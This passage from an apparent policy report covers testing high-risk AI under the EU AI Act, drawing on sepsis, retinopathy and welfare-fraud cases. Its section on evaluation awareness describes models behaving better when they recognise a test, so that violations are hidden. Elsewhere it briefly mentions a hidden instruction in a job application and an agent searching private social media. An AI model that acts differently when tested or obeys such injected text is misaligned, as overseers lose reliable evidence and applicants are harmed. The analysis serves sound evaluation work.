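The timing matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by reflecting that suspicion. Researchers later found that the model could not distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

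The Epic sepsis model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external evaluations with AUROCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

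Epic released a second version in 2022. The original used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while hospitals can train the new one on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had adapted it in this way. To make the sites comparable, they set the alert cutoff at each one so that the model found 60 percent of sepsis cases:

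| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's figure held up well at the four sites. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own validation, and only Michigan's result was below that range, by 0.01. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites.

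But the cutoffs differ greatly. Michigan had to lower its cutoff to 14 to find 60 percent of its sepsis cases, so it would have found fewer with Emory's cutoff of 37. The table also shows a base-rate effect. MetroHealth had a much lower false positive rate than Oregon, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

If a system's intended purpose covers hospitals in general, the provider should therefore test it in several kinds of hospital and report each result. If the cutoff has to vary between sites, the provider should test the procedure for choosing it as well as the model.

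*Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI for sepsis, notes that models with impressive research results can perform inconsistently in practice, and points to differences in patients, healthcare practices and data quality. But the hospitals in these studies are not a random sample, so the studies can't establish how often performance falls at new sites, even for sepsis models. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations had moved to the second version of its sepsis model and that more than 100 still used the first.

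### Accurate results that many patients never got

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, had a different problem. It was more than 90 percent accurate in the laboratory and already had a CE marking when Google took it to clinics in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of those clinics.

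Google had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system processed images remotely, so slow internet connections added delays. One nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in two hours.

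Rejecting an unclear image is safer than guessing, but an accuracy figure that ignores rejections can mislead. A system that rejects 20 percent of images and gets 95 percent of the rest right gives a correct result for only 76 percent of all images. The provider should report the rejection rate and the accuracy, and set a pass mark for each.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of sending every patient whose image was rejected to an ophthalmologist. This avoided some unnecessary journeys without changing the model.

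Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) later reported good results from 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The system was 94.7 percent accurate for sight-threatening disease and found 91.4 percent of such cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked its images. The model still recognised disease well in the clinics. However, the clinics referred 31.5 percent of patients, some because of ungradable images or poor vision, and the trial excluded anyone whose eyes staff could not photograph.

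### A bias correction that didn't last

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for selecting welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Annex III of the AI Act includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so a similar model would probably be high-risk. The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' 2025 article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, for which the city supplied documents, code and aggregate results.

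The city trained Smart Check on past investigations, and more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy". In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A difference this large distorts a risk score. Smart Check flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. Suppose 0.56 was a correct probability in training data where half the cases were positive, so the odds were 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. If the real base rate is 7 percent and nothing else differs, the odds become 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or 0.096. That is a probability of about 9 percent, so most people at the cutoff would not warrant investigation.

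Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. This share was 30 percent higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with non-Western nationalities as for those with Western ones. After the city reweighted the training data, most of the difference by nationality disappeared.

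From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. In November 2023, the city announced that it would drop the system.

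The city's final evaluation was more favourable. According to Openresearch Amsterdam, it found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts have limitations. The model had completely replaced the old method during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports depended on the city to run its analyses, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results. It is therefore unclear whether Smart Check was better than the caseworkers, but the pilot clearly did not confirm the fairness the city had measured beforehand.

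Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the excess of flagged applicants simply by raising the cutoff. It found no equally clear explanation for the reversed bias. A provider that sees such a reversal can't assume that adjusting the weights again will solve the problem, because it doesn't know what changed.

### Testing the software together with its users

In all three cases, staff decided what to do with the system's output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. A provider can check by itself that the override button works, but it has to test the tool with recruiters to learn whether they press the button at the right times.

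The combined performance of the hiring tool and recruiters is difficult to predict from separate tests. With the lenient cutoff, the tool rejects 850 of 1,000 applicants, including 10 suitable ones. Suppose recruiters working alone find 80 percent of suitable people. It does not follow that they would find 8 of the 10 and raise recall from 90 to 98 percent.

That calculation assumes that recruiters' mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. But the ten applicants may have unusual CVs that recruiters also find hard to judge, and the recruiters see the tool's reasons for rejection before they decide. If they reinstate only one of the ten, recall rises to 91 percent. Recruiters may also reject suitable people the tool had shortlisted. If they reinstate one person but reject 9 of those 90, recall falls to 82 percent, below the 90 percent the tool achieves alone.

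A good test would compare the tool alone, recruiters alone, and recruiters with the tool, using the same applications. No recruiter should see the same application twice, since they might remember it. The provider should then report separately how often recruiters correct the tool's errors and how often they reverse its correct results, because a single override rate combines the two.

The test should also resemble ordinary work. Only about one in 85 of the tool's rejections is a mistake, and a recruiter who has just confirmed 84 correct rejections may not look closely at the next. If the provider adds extra errors to save time, recruiters will probably be more alert than they would be at work. But at the realistic error rate, recruiters would have to review about 850 rejections to encounter 10 mistakes. If they rescue 7 of those 10 wrongly rejected people, the Wilson interval for their rescue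 rate still runs from 40 to 89 percent.

The sepsis studies show why the comparison with people matters. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the first version of Epic's model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7 percent of all sepsis cases. These are the patients an alert could most obviously have helped. For the second version, Wong, Currey and colleagues found that correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the site. But an early warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and the study was not designed to measure whether fewer patients died.

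### What robustness tests cover

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or in its environment. A provider can test this by altering the inputs in cases with known answers and comparing the results.

For the hiring tool, a tester could blur a scan, add spelling mistakes or move the education section below the work history. None of these changes should affect the result. The tester could also remove a page or the dates of employment. The tool should then usually pass the application to a recruiter instead of guessing. Unusual inputs might include an empty file, a 40-page CV or an application in Italian, a language the tool's intended purpose doesn't cover.

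The provider should count changed decisions as well as compare accuracy. For example, the tool might get 930 of 1,000 original applications right and 920 of the blurred versions. Accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, but if 40 results changed from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, blurring would have changed the outcome for 70 people.

Some alterations should change the result. If a tester deletes the only qualification that the job requires, the tool should change its rating of the applicant from "suitable" to "unsuitable". Without such tests, a tool that rejects everyone would look perfectly robust, because its decisions would never change.

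Like simulations, these tests cover only what the testers thought of, and artificial blur may differ from the glare, shadow and haste of a busy clinic. More importantly, the testers normally keep the original labels, so they can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. They also don't learn how common the altered cases are in use or how staff respond to them.

Even a sensible response to missing data can leave people without protection. Epic recommends disregarding its second model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour, before a blood count was available, so they had no reliable prediction beforehand. A robustness test could count the missing score as correct behaviour, but a hospital would also want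 to know how many patients it affected.

### Trials in real-world conditions

A trial with real users and cases can reveal problems that testers didn't think to simulate. Under the Act, a trial that meets all the legal conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service, so a provider can run one before completing conformity assessment.

Article 60 governs trials outside regulatory sandboxes. Its main safeguards, many of which the AI Act's *Recital 141* explains, are as follows:

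- The provider must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out.
- The provider must register the trial in an EU database, with limited exceptions.
- Participants must give informed consent. There is an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the test impossible.
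- The trial may last no longer than six months, which the provider can extend by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Qualified people must oversee the trial, and people who are vulnerable because of age or disability must have appropriate protection.
- The provider and deployer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

Since July 2026, Article 60 has also covered systems under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union added a separate Article 60a for Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and now machinery. Member states can choose whether to allow trials of Section B products. Those that do must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require the provider to agree a testing plan with the competent authority.

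Article 60a carries over the rules on consent, duration and qualified oversight, but not the requirement that outputs be reversible. The omission is understandable, because nobody can undo a car's braking after a collision. Without that requirement, the national frameworks need other safeguards, such as a safety driver or a closed road, to meet their duty to ensure a high level of protection.

A regulatory sandbox offers closer supervision. The provider agrees on a plan with an authority and develops, trains or tests its system under that authority's guidance for a limited time. The sandbox may include real-world trials, and since the amendment a single plan can cover both the sandbox and the trials. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI supervision, may also set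 up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

### Why a successful trial can still mislead

Some of the safeguards for participants also make a trial less like ordinary use. Requiring consent, for example, can change the mix of people in the trial. Suppose the provider of the earlier tool, which judged 95 percent of conventional CVs correctly but only 60 percent of unusual ones, requires 90 percent overall. Of 1,000 applicants, 800 have conventional CVs. If 75 percent of them agree to take part, but only 25 percent of the other 200 do, the trial includes 600 conventional CVs and 50 unusual ones. The tool judges 600 of these 650 correctly, or 92 percent, and passes, even though it would fail with 88 percent if all 1,000 applicants were included.

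The provider should still ask for consent, but it can record what kinds of people decline, as far as data protection law allows, and reweight the results to account for them. Reweighting assumes that participants resemble the people with similar CVs who refused, and with 50 unusual CVs the estimate for that group will be imprecise.

Supervision also changes behaviour. Recruiters who know researchers are watching may read more carefully than usual. In the Thai trial, specialists checked every image, but a clinic might later remove this safeguard to save money. The provider should either make such checks part of the intended purpose or test how the system performs without them.

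A short trial can miss seasonal changes and gradual changes in staff habits. Amsterdam's pilot covered three summer months, and a hiring trial in spring could miss the graduates who apply in autumn. Staff may also check every result in the first month and hardly any by the end of the year.

The trial can affect the labels. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, which could make the model seem more accurate than it was. They found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. If a city investigates only the applications its model flags, it won't discover the problems the model missed. Investigating a random sample of unflagged applications would help, although it would burden some people who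 had done nothing wrong.

A provider can avoid influencing staff by running a silent trial, in which the system processes real cases but nobody sees its output. This gives better evidence about the software but doesn't show how staff would use it, so the provider should follow it with a trial in which they see the results. Ideally, some sites would continue with the old method for comparison. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, Amsterdam had promised to decide after its pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents. But by switching entirely to the model, it gave up a side-by-side comparison, the most direct way to find out.

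### What the deployer has to do

Deployers control some of the conditions of use. Article 26 requires them to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the instructions require a recruiter to check each rejection, the employer has to give recruiters enough time to do it.

Under Article 26(4), deployers must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, but only to the extent that they control the data. An employer can't choose who applies for a job, but it can choose which documents to upload, whether to accept photographs of CVs, and how accurately to write the job requirements that the tool compares applications with. A clinic can darken a room or replace a poor camera, though it may not be able to improve the local internet connection.

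Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to test a system on their own cases before relying on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that hospitals do so, and their results suggest that this should be normal practice wherever performance varies between sites. A provider can include such a test in the instructions for use, and the deployer's duty to follow those instructions would then cover it.

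Such a check is useful even when it is too small to estimate accuracy well. If the hiring tool misreads one photographed CV in five, an employer that tests it on 20 photographed CVs has a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The employer can then ask applicants for typed CVs, or have a recruiter read the photographed ones, before the tool rejects anyone.

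## Testing systems built on general-purpose models

A firm selling the hiring tool today could use another company's large language model instead of training its own. The tool would send the model each application, along with written instructions and the employer's job requirements, and show the recruiter the model's answer. Such a tool is quick to build but awkward to test against an intended purpose.

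The underlying model was designed for general use, not for hiring. It can also translate contracts, write code and answer medical questions, so its developer has no single task to test and probably can't tell the firm how well it sorts applications. The purpose statement narrows the firm's testing, because the firm only has to check whether the finished tool does what the statement describes.

The inputs and outputs are open-ended too. An applicant can write anything in a covering letter, including a hidden instruction telling the model to rate the applicant highly. The tool also gives reasons for each rejection, which recruiters rely on when they check the decision. Someone has to grade these reasons, which, unlike the simple verdict "unsuitable", can be partly right, or accurate but misleading. If the firm uses a second language model to grade them, it first has to compare that model's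 grades with human ones.

The same CV may get a different result on a second run, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The result may also change if the applicant rewords "led a team of five" as "managed five people".

### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, including testing. The rule covers general-purpose systems that were already on the market and were not high-risk before.

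*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not altered the chat system's software, but it is now the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose. A company that builds on a bare model, with no finished system around it, is a provider regardless of any change of purpose, because it has developed a new system.

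It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when it licenses an assistant for all its staff and people in HR use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, but still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr doubts that the rules give a definite answer, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, but the difficulty is real. If the employer counts as a provider, it has to choose metrics and collect labelled job applications, though it may have no AI engineers. If it doesn't, and the assistant's maker has excluded hiring from the intended purpose, nobody has to test the assistant on CVs, even though its comparisons may affect who gets an interview.

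In May 2026, the European Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

### What suppliers have to hand over

The European Union made Article 25(2) more specific in July 2026. Once someone else has turned a system into a high-risk one, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. Where relevant, it must supply:

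- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with the provider obligations in Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on broad purposes, a general-purpose assistant also stays out of the high-risk category if its provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. The same wording could therefore free a company both from testing its assistant for hiring and from helping others to test it. A firm that builds a hiring tool on that assistant still has all the duties of a provider.

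Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The exemption in paragraph 2 refers only to that paragraph, so on a literal reading a supplier that forbids high-risk uses still needs an agreement under paragraph 4. The supplier would probably refuse to sign, and the provider would have to find another one.

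Paragraph 4 exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, but not those that publish general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this will work for a model that anyone can download, because its developer may not know who uses it and can hardly sign an agreement with every user.

Together, these duties give the firm most of what it needs to test how the finished tool behaves. It can run 1,000 labelled applications through the tool and count the errors without knowing how the model works. The supplier's list of failure modes can help the firm choose difficult cases. But the list contains only the failures the supplier knows about, and a supplier that never tried its model on job applications won't have found the ones specific to hiring.

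The firm is less able to find out why the tool scored as it did. If it took its test CVs from a public dataset, the model may have been trained on them, which would inflate the score, and the firm usually can't check. It can reduce this risk by using new applications that have never been online. If the tool fails on a few cases, the firm may also be unable to tell whether the failures share a cause inside the model. "Targeted" access is unlikely to include the training data, and a small firm has little power to demand more from a large supplier. The firm should therefore negotiate test access and notice of model updates before it builds the tool.

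### Evidence about the model, evidence about the system

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a high-risk system is built on a general-purpose model, the model and the system are separate objects of regulation. The model's developer has duties for the model, and the system's provider has duties for the system. Evidence about the model also needs to be kept separate from evidence about the system.

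Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark score is evidence about the model, but Article 9 requires the provider to test the whole system. In a CV-screening tool, the system also includes the prompt, the software that extracts text from CVs, the rule for turning an answer into "suitable" or "unsuitable", and the screen the recruiter sees.

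Suppose the model judges 97 percent of cleanly typed applications correctly. The extraction software scrambles two-column CVs, which make up a tenth of the total, so the tool judges half of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is then about 92 percent, and no test of the model alone would reveal the problem.

Even as evidence about models, many benchmarks are weak. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with the help of a language model, and assigned the remaining ones to 29 expert reviewers. Among their findings:

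| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used random sampling for at least some tasks | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues also show that reusing convenient questions can mislead. Some benchmarks take questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because pupils sit it without a calculator. A model's score on these questions would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

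The review covers conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those from specialist fields. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and when two of them assessed the same article, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

A benchmark is more convincing if its results agree with those of other benchmarks for the same ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this idea to tests of mathematical reasoning, along with the requirement that their scores be distinguishable from scores for other abilities. Even if a supplier's model did well on all of these tests, the firm would still have to show that mathematical reasoning is relevant to sorting applications for a call centre.

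Benchmarks are useful for choosing between models and for deciding where to look for faults. If a model is known to misread text in images, the firm should include plenty of scanned and photographed CVs in its own test.

### Being right every time

Most benchmark scores measure how often a model is right on a single try. If the probability of a right answer is *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of being right on all *k* tries is:

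*p*<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model has a 98 percent chance of being right on each attempt, it would have a 92 percent chance of being right four times out of four, and only a 72 percent chance of being right 16 times out of 16.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 models. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would be right on all four of four tries at the same question, and on all 16 tries at a family (four for each question).

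The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right on all 16. This table compares the results for three models with what the formula predicts:

| Model | One try | Four tries, measured | Four tries, if independent | 16 tries, measured | 16 tries, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91% | 92.4% | 70% |
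| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 69% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 22% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did much better than the formula predicts, because repeated tries at the same question are not independent. A model tends to get the same questions right each time and the same ones wrong. A model that always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other two scores 98 percent whether it has to be right once or four times. The formula gives 92 percent for four tries because it assumes that every question has the same 2 percent chance of going wrong on each try.

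*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports an even stronger pattern for a small coding agent, which attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. About 20 percent of all runs succeeded. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the agent would have failed all eight attempts on only about 23 tasks, and would almost certainly not have solved any task all eight times.

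Rewording a question gives more information than repeating it. Kelly and colleagues found that, for the 12 best models, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its variants. Depending on the model, 61 to 85 percent of the four-question families with any failure had failures on only one question. A provider that tests a single wording could easily miss the one that produces failures.

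Different models often fail on the same wording. Of four variants of a spatial-reasoning question, one caused 15 of the 18 models to fail, while the other three variants caused few errors. A firm that uses one model to check another can't assume that the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

These results don't provide failure rates for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. They also gave the models no tools or system prompt, so they weren't testing finished products. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. Human testers answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, but no tester tried the same question twice or was given the variants.

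The study also shows that reliability can depend heavily on settings that the system's provider may control. Several of the models can be set to reason more or less before they answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right on all 16 tries for 68 percent of families at its highest setting and 35 percent at its lowest. Gemini 4 Neon did about equally well at both of its settings. A firm that tests its tool at the highest setting and sells it at a lower one to save money has tested a different system from the one it sells.

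If the hiring tool has a single-try recall of 90 percent, it might find the same 90 of 100 suitable applicants on every run and never find the other ten. Or it might have a 90 percent chance of finding each applicant on each run, in which case it would find only about 66 of them on all of four runs. In the second case, the firm could raise recall to about 97 percent by running the tool three times and taking the majority result. That wouldn't help in the first case, because the tool would reject the same ten people every time.

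The firm should therefore run each test application several times, with a few harmless changes of wording, and report how many applicants get the right result every time, some of the time, or never. The repeats don't count towards the sample size. Removing the random element would make the tool's results more repeatable, including its mistakes.

### When a model recognises a test

A test score is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Some language models can tell the two apart. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use better than chance, though the best did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found signals in the internal activity of each that separated test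 prompts from ordinary ones.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But it also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

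Test results can make a model look better or worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Suppose a tool breaks a rule in 2 percent of real cases, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test cases, its measured failure rate will be about 1 percent. If it recognises all of them, it will pass a test of 300 cases without a failure, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of about 1 percent, half the true rate. More test cases of the same kind would only make the provider more confident in the wrong figure.

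This is probably a minor concern when the firm measures how accurately the hiring tool sorts CVs. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* notes that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability tests. The firm should worry more about tests of whether the tool refuses a recruiter's instruction to reject older applicants, or whether it stays within its permissions.

A firm can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real applications, with the applicants' permission, and the same prompts and software as in normal use. A silent trial is even harder to recognise because the cases are live. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition inside a model, but they need access to its internals, which a firm using another company's model over the internet usually doesn't have. None of these methods can prove that a model never recognised the test, so the firm should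 not rely on good test behaviour alone where a violation would do serious harm.

### Agents and combined systems

An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, often using other software. Nannini and colleagues describe hiring agents that screen and rank applicants, schedule interviews, draft rejection emails and conduct first interviews by chat, and they classify these agents as high-risk. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. It adds that the Commission's thinking on how to regulate them is "only preliminary".

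The European Commission's draft rule on treating connected components as one system also covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A module that would be exempt on its own, perhaps because it only prepares documents, can lose its exemption when part of such a system. BSA objects that this abandons the Act's risk-based approach.

BSA has a point about suppliers of minor components, who may not know what others will connect their components to. But the Commission's approach makes sense for testing. If a document-preparation module leaves out an applicant's foreign degree, the ranking module will score an incomplete application, and a test of the ranking module on complete applications won't detect the error.

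Treating the agent as one system greatly increases what the provider has to test. If a hiring agent takes six steps for each application and chooses between three actions at each step, it can follow 3<sup>6</sup>, or 729, different paths. A test on 1,000 applications would cover the common paths well but miss many of the rare ones. If each step were right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would be right about 89 percent of the time. In practice, the steps depend on one another, so the provider has to measure the whole sequence. The provider also has to check how the agent reached its result. An agent that searched for applicants' private social media accounts to make its shortlist would have failed, even if every name on the list was right.

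Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that connects four systems from different vendors, each of which performs acceptably by itself. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery. The second uses this estimate to recommend a dose of anaesthetic, and the third uses the same estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The fourth uses the third system's output to help allocate beds.

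If the first system wrongly rates a frail patient as low-risk, the anaesthetic advice will be less cautious and the ward alarm will sound only at worse readings, so a single error weakens both safeguards for that patient. Testing the alarm with correct risk ratings would not reveal this, so someone needs to test it with the ratings the first system produces, including the wrong ones. However, no vendor has sold the combination, and Schnurr considers it an open question how the responsibility should be divided.

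Agents can also take on a purpose that nobody gave them. If an employer asks a general office agent to "get this vacancy filled", the agent might start ranking applicants, even though nobody would have planned a test for hiring. Schnurr notes that Article 25(1)(c) fits such cases badly because it assumes that somebody decided to change the system's purpose.

Nannini and colleagues think a provider should first list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also recommend limiting an agent's permissions through controls outside the language model. For example, a provider could let the hiring agent draft rejection emails but give it no access to the software that sends them. That restriction holds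 whatever steps the agent takes and whether or not the model detects that it is being tested.

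## Who checks the tests and what a certificate means

Article 43 of the Act determines when someone outside the company must examine a provider's tests before release. It does not require this for most Annex III uses, including hiring.

| Systems | Procedure | Who sees the results before release | Who may repeat the tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as hiring and credit scoring | Internal control | Provider | Provider |
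| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), standards fully applied | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Provider, and the notified body if chosen | The same |
| Annex III, point 1, standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body | Provider and notified body | Provider and notified body |
| Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law | Provider and, in most cases, a notified body | The same |

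A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. Many existing notified bodies are testing companies that already certify products such as medical devices.

### Internal control

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 43* page requires providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to use internal control. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system, the policies and procedures by which it runs development, testing and monitoring, complies with Article 17. The provider then examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It also verifies that its development process and its monitoring after release match the documentation.

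Annex VI doesn't require the provider to rerun any tests or to have someone who did not build the system check them. The engineer who chose the pass mark for the hiring tool may also confirm that it was appropriate.

If a tool passes only after several attempts, its technical documentation must include the reports of the failed attempts. Under internal control, though, no outsider has to read those reports before the tool goes on sale.

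Outsiders can check a provider's tests later. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, in which Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and data sets where they need it for their work. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient. An equality body can request the documentation through the authority. An authority could therefore repeat the hiring test in full, but only for the products it decides to investigate.

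On its *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page, the European Commission expects complaints from individuals to make an essential contribution to enforcement. Relying on complaints will work badly for hiring. Applicants should know that an employer used an AI tool, because Article 26 requires the employer to tell them, but nobody can infer from one rejection whether the tool misses 10 or 45 of every 100 suitable people.

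### Biometrics and the effect of standards

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Providers of these systems may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications the Commission has adopted in place of those standards. If the standards don't exist, or a provider has followed only part of them, the provider must use a notified body. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body must assess the restricted part.

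No harmonised standard yet covers accuracy or robustness, so every biometric provider would need a notified body if the rules applied today. Once a full set of standards exists, a provider that follows them can assess itself. Biometrics is the only area of Annex III with any outside checking, and progress on standards will reduce that checking.

A provider can normally choose its notified body. But when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

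The European Union added another exception in July 2026. It made the AI Office responsible for assessing systems before release if they need outside assessment and the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The same applies to systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. It can withdraw the task if the body performs it inadequately. This gives the notified body a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as the provider, although the provider still pays it directly.

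### AI in regulated products

Providers of AI in products under Section A of Annex I follow the conformity procedure in the product's own legislation, and the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 become part of that assessment. The maker of a diagnostic system therefore doesn't need two separate procedures. If a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the product procedure applies. Since the July amendment, the assessment must also cover the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, which a manufacturer can integrate into the one it already runs for its products.

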